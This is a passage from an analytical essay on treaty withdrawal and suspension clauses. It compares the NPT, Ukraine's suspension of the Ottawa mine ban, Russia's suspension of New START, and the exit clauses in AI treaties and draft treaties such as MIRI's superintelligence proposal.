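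The three-month notice period for withdrawal is dangerous because it would give Israel and the United States time to decide whether to attack before Iran's legal obligations ended. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that other governments would almost certainly take a withdrawal as a sign that Iran wanted nuclear weapons or the option of building them. He also expected withdrawal to complicate civilian nuclear cooperation, particularly with Russia.

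Advocates of leaving answer that Iran has already suffered these consequences as a member. In Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), the lawmaker Qashqavi questions the treaty's relevance after the attacks. Baghaei has complained that Iran was subjected to the worst kind of military aggression despite fully meeting its obligations. The IAEA Board disputes that Iran met them, but the complaint that membership did not protect Iran is fair. Evans had warned in 2021 that withdrawal might provoke strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, but the strikes came while Iran was still in the treaty. The second campaign also began while Iran was negotiating with the United States.

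Membership did not protect Iran from attack, but that does not show that leaving would. Withdrawal would not remove the American or Israeli forces that threaten its plants, and it would give both governments a new argument for using them. It would also weaken Iran's complaint, which Iraq made in 1981, that a country outside the treaty bombed a member's safeguarded facilities.

Withdrawal would help Iran most if it had decided to build a nuclear weapon. Bakhshayesh Ardestani would prefer Iran to get the weapon first and leave the NPT afterwards, but that would breach Article II of the treaty. To stay within the law, Iran would have to give three months' notice before getting a weapon, and that period would be dangerous because Iran would not yet have the weapon's protection.

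## Two other arms treaties suspended during the war in Ukraine

Iran could lawfully leave the NPT during a war, because Article X makes no exception for states that are fighting. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, does not let a state leave while it is at war, so Ukraine, which was fighting Russia, declared the treaty suspended in July 2025 instead. Russia had suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023.

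### Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention

Members of the Ottawa Convention agree "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains. Under Article 20, a member may withdraw by giving notice and fully explaining its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, receives the notice. But if the state "is engaged in an armed conflict" when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

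The test applies at the end of the notice period, so a state can be at peace when it gives notice and still be unable to leave. Estonia gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. If Russia had attacked it in November, Estonia would have had to fight without mines. Latvia and Lithuania left on the same day as Estonia, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The United Nations' *Chapter XXVI*, the official record of the treaty's membership, lists each of the five withdrawals as "subject to the condition set forth in the said paragraph", meaning the rule on armed conflict.

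The 1949 Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims contain a similar rule. The NPT's negotiators therefore had a model for barring withdrawal during war almost twenty years before they finished their own treaty, but they did not use it. This supports Rusk's view that a state caught in a limited war could invoke Article X.

### Ukraine's notice of July 2025

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to take Ukraine out of the Ottawa Convention. The foreign ministry said the treaty had put the country in an unjust position by limiting its ability to defend itself (Petrenko, 2025, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*). Three days later the lawmaker Fedir Venislavskyi acknowledged that Article 20 of the convention was an obstacle to withdrawal (Media Center Ukraine, 2025, *Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention involves key procedural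 hurdles for Ukraine*).

The government then switched from withdrawal to suspension. Parliament passed the law on 15 July with 299 votes, and Ukraine notified the UN on 18 July. In a single sentence in the depositary notice, the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), Ukraine invokes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in general terms and announces that it "has decided, as of July 17, 2025, to suspend the operation of the Convention".

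Ukraine gave no reasons in the notice, but the law itself describes the suspension as "guided by the provisions of Article 62", the rule on fundamental change of circumstances, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* reports that the suspension is to last until Russia's armed aggression has completely stopped.

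Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, explain in *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2025) why Ukraine suspended the treaty instead of withdrawing. The government told parliament that Ukraine shared the treaty's aims and intended to comply again once the military threat had passed, so withdrawing permanently did not seem advisable.

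### Whether a state can suspend a treaty it may not leave

Ukraine argues that it could not foresee a full-scale Russian invasion when it accepted the mine ban convention. It says it relied at the time on the Budapest Memorandum, the 1994 security assurances in which Russia promised not to use force against it. It also cites what it describes as the Russian leadership's intention to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. Zavorotko and Plotnikov concede that the outbreak of a war would not be enough by itself to justify suspension, because the convention was written to apply in wartime.

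Ukraine's most sympathetic argument is that the treaty binds only one of the two armies. Russia never joined it and has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine since 2022. The ban was little burden to Ukraine in peacetime, but it now denies Ukraine a weapon that Russia uses freely. Zavorotko and Plotnikov add that Ukrainians know better than anyone the harm mines do to civilians, and still judged it worse to let Russian forces advance and mine more land.

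Other parts of the argument are weaker. Ukraine ratified the convention in 2005 knowing that its largest neighbour was outside it, and a member's duties under the treaty do not depend on what non-members do. Russia also broke the Budapest assurances in 2014, when it seized Crimea, yet Ukraine stayed in the treaty for eleven more years. It cut its stockpile from about 5.6 million mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020 and promised to destroy the rest after the war. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state can lose the right to plead changed circumstances if it knows the facts and carries on as before. Ukraine could answer that it warned the depositary about the problem in 2016 and 2018, and that the 2022 invasion was on a far larger scale.

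The main obstacle to Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban is the treaty's wording. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) cites the ban on reservations and the phrase "under any circumstances", which the drafters took from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The ILC articles also give Ukraine little help, even on self-defence, because the treaty is designed to apply in wartime.

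Human Rights Watch also argues that states cannot, in principle, invoke Article 62, because Article 73 takes the outbreak of hostilities outside the Vienna Convention. This goes too far, since Article 73 leaves open whether they can.

Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, is more cautious in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). Even if the right to withdraw includes a lesser right to suspend, as one could argue, a suspension based on Article 20 must also meet that article's conditions. It could therefore begin only when the war ended, when Ukraine would no longer want it. Kolb quickly rules out most other grounds for suspension. For example, Russia cannot have breached the treaty because it is not a party, and Ukraine is physically able to refrain from laying mines.

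Kolb leaves a little room for a plea of changed circumstances. He notes that Article 62 excludes only changes the parties actually foresaw, not all those they could have foreseen, and that the convention is partly a disarmament treaty as well as a law-of-war treaty. On that view, the plea might work better against the ban on stockpiling than against the ban on use. That room seems narrow, because the words "never under any circumstances" apply to both bans.

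Even with valid grounds, Ukraine could not have suspended the treaty immediately. It is a party to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and Article 65 requires a state to give its reasons and normally to wait at least three months for objections. Ukraine dated its suspension to the day before it notified the UN. If another party objects in time, the two sides must seek a settlement, and the suspending state cannot go ahead with the suspension on its own.

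### The objections and the meetings of 2025 and 2026

Belgium, Austria and Switzerland sent their objections to the depositary on 17 October 2025, a day before three months had passed. Norway followed on 20 October and Colombia in December, while Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine. Switzerland condemned Russia's war and its use of mines "in the strongest possible terms" but held that Ukraine's announcement "has no legal effect", in Kolb's translation.

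The parties discussed the matter at their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) records that they "affirmed that the Convention does not allow the suspension of its operation". They called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage further, and invited it to a cooperative dialogue. They expressed only regret about the five states that had given notice to leave, and acknowledged that those states were exercising their national sovereignty under Article 20.

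The finding carries weight as the members' shared reading of their own treaty, though Ukraine is not listed as a participant. Zavorotko and Plotnikov had argued beforehand that such a meeting has no power to judge violations, and that its opinion would have little authority for Ukraine after it had failed for over a decade to deal with a non-member's attack on a member. They are right that no court is set to hear the case, and the meeting attached no penalty to its finding.

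Ukraine has still acted in some ways like a party to the treaty. The same report welcomes Kyiv's updated mine-clearance plan but criticizes Ukraine's failure to destroy its stockpile. *Clearing the Mines 2025*, published by the monitoring group Mine Action Review, accuses Ukraine of using anti-personnel mines.

The 2026 annual meeting ran from 30 November to 4 December under Zambia's presidency. On its fourth day, Global Rift reported that Ukraine still claimed to have suspended the convention, and that Canada and the UN were among those who said it could not. The parties showed no sign of having softened their position. A UN report that June still counted Ukraine among the 162 members, as a party that had "indicated suspension", according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). Lebanon had joined the convention despite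 fighting on its territory.

### Russia's suspension of New START

New START entered into force in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's bases. The two sides also exchanged full data twice a year and told each other when missiles moved or changed status.

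Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia temporarily exempted its sites from inspection under a provision in the treaty's protocol. It argued that Western sanctions and flight bans prevented its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. That December, drones struck the Engels air base, where Russia kept bombers covered by the treaty, and Russia blamed Ukraine.

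President Vladimir Putin announced the suspension of New START on 21 February 2023. He said Western specialists had helped equip the drones that attacked Russia's strategic air bases, and called it absurd to expect Russia to let Americans inspect such sites in those conditions. The same day, the foreign ministry made the legal argument that American hostility amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. It also accused the United States of breaching the treaty by leaving converted launchers and bombers out of its count.

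Russia could lawfully have withdrawn from New START under its exit clause, which closely follows Article X of the NPT. Withdrawal would have ended the treaty, since it had only two parties. By suspending it instead, Russia could stop inspections while presenting itself as willing to return.

The United States called the suspension legally invalid and held that Russia was still bound by the treaty. It withheld its own half-yearly data from March 2023. On 1 June it also stopped providing flight-test data and most notifications about its missiles and launchers, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It described these steps as countermeasures that it would reverse if Russia resumed compliance. The term was consistent with its view that the treaty still applied, because a state needs to justify withholding something as a countermeasure only if it still owes it.

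Both governments said they would keep to the three numerical limits, and both continued to announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. But neither could still check the other's numbers on the ground. Early in 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times, though the department could not be sure without inspections.

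New START allowed only one extension, which the two sides used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same, but this would have been a political promise without inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which ended any prospect of settling whether the suspension had been valid.

### How the two suspensions compare

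| | Ukraine and the Ottawa Convention | Russia and New START |
|---|---|---|
| Clause available | Withdrawal on six months' notice, delayed until any war ends | Withdrawal on three months' notice, even in wartime |
| Ground claimed | Changed circumstances, after an invasion and broken security assurances | Changed circumstances and alleged American breaches |
| Response of other parties | Objections, and a finding that the treaty does not allow suspension | A declaration of invalidity, then countermeasures |

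Russia and Ukraine both argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not rely on a change that results from its own breach of an obligation owed to another party to the treaty. This rule counts against Russia's argument but not Ukraine's. Russia's invasion of Ukraine broke the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, an obligation it owes to every UN member, and the hostility it complained of was largely a response to that invasion.

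Other parties rejected Ukraine's suspension as well as Russia's. This makes it harder for an attacked state to argue that sympathy for its situation will lead other parties to accept an unwritten right to suspend. However, only a handful of governments formally objected to Ukraine's notice, and none retaliated.

The Ottawa case is a weaker precedent for safeguards than the meeting's finding suggests. The mine ban itself contains the words "under any circumstances", but for safeguards those words come only from the Agency, not from the agreements. The NPT also lacks the mine ban's rule against leaving in wartime.

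Ukraine's earlier conduct may be a more useful example for an attacked state. Before 2025 it told the UN that its application of the mine ban treaty in occupied areas was "limited and not guaranteed", but it did not claim to have suspended the treaty. According to Zavorotko and Plotnikov, there was no reaction. The claim of non-performance covered only places Ukraine could not reach, and Ukraine took a similar approach to nuclear safeguards at the plants Russia seized.

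Neither treaty has an inspectorate like the IAEA. Members of the Ottawa Convention report on themselves, and a state can obey its central rule by doing nothing, so questions about inspecting rubble or keeping inspectors safe hardly arise. Under New START, Russia and the United States were each inspected by their main rival, so Russia's fear that inspections would help an attacker was easier to understand than the same fear about the IAEA, whose inspectors are international staff and must keep what they learn confidential.

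The IAEA has no real equivalent to the American countermeasures either. The United States could withhold data that Russia wanted, but the IAEA owes Iran little that it could withhold, apart from technical assistance.

A promise to keep the limits without inspections was also worth more under New START than it would be in Iran. Satellite images can show missile silos, submarines and bombers, though not the number of warheads on each missile, but they cannot show cylinders of enriched uranium stored in a tunnel.

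## Exit clauses in AI treaties and treaty proposals

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which governments began signing in September 2024, would be easier to leave than the NPT or the Ottawa Convention. Proposals for treaties to restrict dangerous AI borrow much more from the NPT, and one uses the wording of Article X.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The AI convention of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, commits its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 35 (Council of Europe, 2024), any party may denounce, or withdraw from, the convention "at any time" by notifying the organisation's Secretary General. It need not give reasons, so other governments have none to review. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, which makes the notice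 period between three and four months. For example, a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May.

A state at war would seldom need this clause. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention also has no international inspectors whom a state might want to keep out. Each party sets up its own oversight bodies and reports periodically to a conference of the parties.

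When Ukraine signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2025, it declared that the convention would not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Russia's aggression ends and Ukraine regains control, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Two months later it suspended the landmine ban for the whole country. The AI declaration has a much firmer legal basis, because Article 32 lets each state specify the territory to which the convention applies.

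The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, but the Dutch Treaty Database shows no other ratification among the 21 signatories, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Japan. At least four more ratifications are needed, and three of those must come from member states because the EU is not one.

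### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty and commentary by four MIRI researchers. The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

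The draft would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and would require monitoring of training above 10^22. States would have to use declared facilities, open to inspectors, to house any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A Coalition Technical Body would do roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear material. An Executive Council above it would at first have only two members, the United States and China.

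Before MIRI's proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a moratorium on dangerous AI development. A preliminary version of the MIRI text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters called it illustrative and described themselves as "not well-versed in international law". MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) again describes fifteen articles, the first of which follows Article I of the NPT. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal under the same title in conference proceedings that July.

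Article XV of the 2025 draft takes its grounds for withdrawal almost word for word from the NPT. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement's subject matter have jeopardized its supreme interests. But the article omits the two requirements on which Bunn and Timerbaev based their case for outside review. The withdrawing state notifies only the Coalition Technical Body, and it does not have to state the events behind its decision. On paper, the state is even more clearly the judge of its own reasons than under the NPT. This is a little surprising, since Scher and colleagues write that the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal".

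Before withdrawing, a state must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help the other parties certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or disable them permanently under supervision.

Under the Vienna Group of Ten's plan, safeguards would continue after a country left the NPT, so inspectors would still need access to that country. The draft AI treaty avoids this difficulty because the equipment, including chips the country made itself, would be removed before the country left.

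The weakness is that the duty depends on a year of cooperation from a government that has decided to go. North Korea cut the IAEA's seals before it even announced its second withdrawal. A state that left because it feared a rival was close to superintelligence would have even less reason to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers are hard to build in practice, and they list stronger ones that governments could add:

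- American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters.
- New chips could carry hardware locks that need regular approval from several governments.
- States could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

A kill switch would enforce the treaty without the consent of a state that leaves it, but in wartime it would also let an enemy permanently shut down AI systems that the treaty allows.

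### Force against violators

Article XII of the draft permits "Protective Actions" against any state, party or not, when there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, a state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking it must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties, including the target if it is a party, promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

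Article XV keeps former members subject to Article XII, so leaving the treaty gives them no protection. Scher and colleagues say they made the threat explicit because deterrence is central to the agreement and because a written rule can limit abuse.

Any party may decide to act, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. Security Council vetoes already give the permanent members similar protection.

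The legal basis is also open to dispute. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and extends it to pre-emptive action, whereas Iran argued after the American strikes of 2025 that self-defence requires an actual armed attack. Parties could at least agree among themselves not to retaliate, but a state outside the treaty has made no such agreement, and the Charter's ban on force protects it regardless of what the members have signed.

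### A shorter notice period

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) makes a recommendation but does not draft a treaty. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train an AI model, and that some weaker states remain outside. The cap would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. A party could withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

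The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the cap before that country catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke sets the notice period at the same length. If data centres became quicker to build, the period would have to shrink. Reliable monitoring of chips in outside countries would give members earlier warning and weaken the case for such a short period.

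Finke notes that 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. The appendix gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three, so the proposed period is slightly longer than the NPT's.

The table sets these clauses beside those of the two arms treaties.

| Text | Notice | Grounds for leaving | Who judges | After exit | War or force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
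| NPT, Article X | 3 months | Extraordinary events that have jeopardized supreme interests | The leaving state, though some lawyers favour outside review | Safeguards agreement ends and the state keeps its material | No rule |
| Ottawa Convention, Article 20 | 6 months | Any, with a full explanation | The leaving state | The treaty's mine ban ends | No exit until the war ends |
| Council of Europe, Article 35 | 3 to 4 months | None required | No one | The treaty's duties end | Defence is outside the treaty |
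| Scher and colleagues, Article XV | 12 months | As in the NPT | The leaving state | Large chip clusters already removed or disabled | Force allowed against violators, including former members |
| Finke | 4 months | Extraordinary events | Left open | Left open | No rule proposed |

Finke describes a rule similar to Ottawa's in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed. A state must give 12 months' notice to withdraw, and it stays bound until any war it is fighting has ended. Finke does not recommend copying the wartime restriction for AI. Article XV of the MIRI draft does not contain one, so a party at war could give notice and leave after the usual year.

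### Strict and loose exits

Both proposals use North Korea as a warning, but they draw different conclusions from it. Scher and colleagues argue that a departing state should have to give up its chips, partly because North Korea left the NPT to continue its nuclear programme and UN sanctions did not stop it. They also cite those sanctions, first imposed in 2006, as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. The sanctions are only a partial precedent for their draft, because the Security Council did not authorise force, whereas Article XII would let individual treaty members decide for themselves to use it.

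Finke is more concerned with the disputes that follow a contested exit. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. In fact, UN bodies have mostly avoided the question, which supports Finke's point about disputes better than a clear ruling would. Finke does not say how members should treat a withdrawal they consider inconsistent with the treaty.

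Neither Article XV nor Finke's recommendation has a separate rule for a state that is in breach when it gives notice of withdrawal. Goldschmidt proposed such a rule for the NPT.

The argument for a strict exit clause is that a single withdrawal could do great damage. The NPT has kept the number of nuclear-armed states low, but not at zero. Scher and colleagues consider a similar record unacceptable for AI, because they regard even one superintelligence as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange. They also fear that one country's exit would set off a race. Their draft leaves existing chips in use, so a state that withdrew with its data centres intact could move quickly. A long notice period gives other states time to respond, but removing the chips matters more.

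The argument for a looser exit clause is that it makes states more likely to join a treaty and comply with it. Finke expects governments to change their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields, and therefore to want a plausible way out. Without one, a state is more likely to cheat. The NPT's history supports the argument for a looser clause, since its withdrawal clause was partly a concession to West Germany and Italy.

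Under Article XIV of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees to them, while an NPT amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The United States and China could therefore change every other member's obligations. A member that objected could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters, and many governments might see that as a reason not to join.

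Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about enforcement. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's data centres and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, a strict clause would be hard to enforce against a large power. The MIRI draft assumes that members are willing to use sabotage and air strikes. That threat might deter a small state, but it is much less credible between the United States and China, the two countries whose withdrawal would matter most.

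Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state could build frontier AI. The paper cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. But that treaty let a party leave after about 14 years, on two years' notice and without giving reasons, so it is better evidence for a minimum period of membership than for having no exit.

Without an exit clause, a dissatisfied state would have to rely on the general law of treaties. Finke suggests that the rise of an outside competitor might count as a fundamental change of circumstances. But states that had discussed this scenario during negotiations could hardly claim that they had not foreseen it.

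### A data centre attacked while under inspection

Suppose a member of the MIRI agreement keeps 2,000 H100 chips in a declared data centre. In a war that has nothing to do with AI, a neighbouring country that is not a member hits the building with missiles. The owners find 1,400 wrecked chips and cannot account for the other 600.

The draft's articles on chips, inspections, force and withdrawal (V, X, XII and XV) contain no rule on whether inspections continue after such an attack. Finke does not discuss the situation. Two provisions in Article V would help, although the draft does not present them as wartime rules.

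The first concerns damaged equipment. Broken chips still count as working ones until the Coalition Technical Body arranges to certify their destruction, so all 2,000 would still be counted, like the uranium in Iran's ruined plants. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned training level of 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, the 600 missing chips would need about 20 days.

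The second provision covers moving chips out of danger. A state must normally give 14 days' notice of a transfer and wait for approval. In an emergency, it may move chips at once for safety or security reasons, but it must notify the Coalition Technical Body and the Executive Council as soon as practicable. The Technical Body then verifies the move. A government in Iran's position in June 2025 could therefore lawfully move its chips before giving notice, but it would still have to report where they went.

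Inspectors' access would be harder to settle. If the Executive Council called a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site), the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The article has no exception for unexploded bombs or continuing strikes, so a state that kept inspectors out for either reason would have to rely on force majeure or necessity.

Under the AI draft, an attacked state would also have a stronger objection to sharing information than Iran has. Members must give the Coalition Technical Body a register of their chip clusters, including locations, updated every 90 days. The Technical Body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of gathering chips in a few known places is that they are easier to disable. Iran can only allege that inspections help its enemies choose targets, whereas the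 AI draft is partly meant to help two governments find and disable data centres.

The case is different if the attacker is a member enforcing Article XII. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for such action, including the bombing of Iraq in 1998, Stuxnet (a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges), and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. They do not mention that the 2025 strikes left the IAEA unable to locate Iran's most highly enriched uranium. A strike on a data centre could similarly leave any surviving chips unaccounted for, since they would be easier to move and hide than a working cluster.

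The draft gives the target a reason to let inspectors back in. A Protective Action must end once the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has stopped, or verifies that the state has surrendered or destroyed the chips. Inspections would therefore come before the end of the attack, which is the reverse of the order Iran wants. But the United States and China can each veto decisions of the Technical Body, so if either was the attacker, it could apparently withhold the certificate and continue attacking.

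The attacked state could also give notice of withdrawal, since a strike on a monitored data centre is plainly related to the agreement's subject matter. It would gain little, because it would have to give up its remaining large chip clusters within the year and Article XII would still apply to it after it left.
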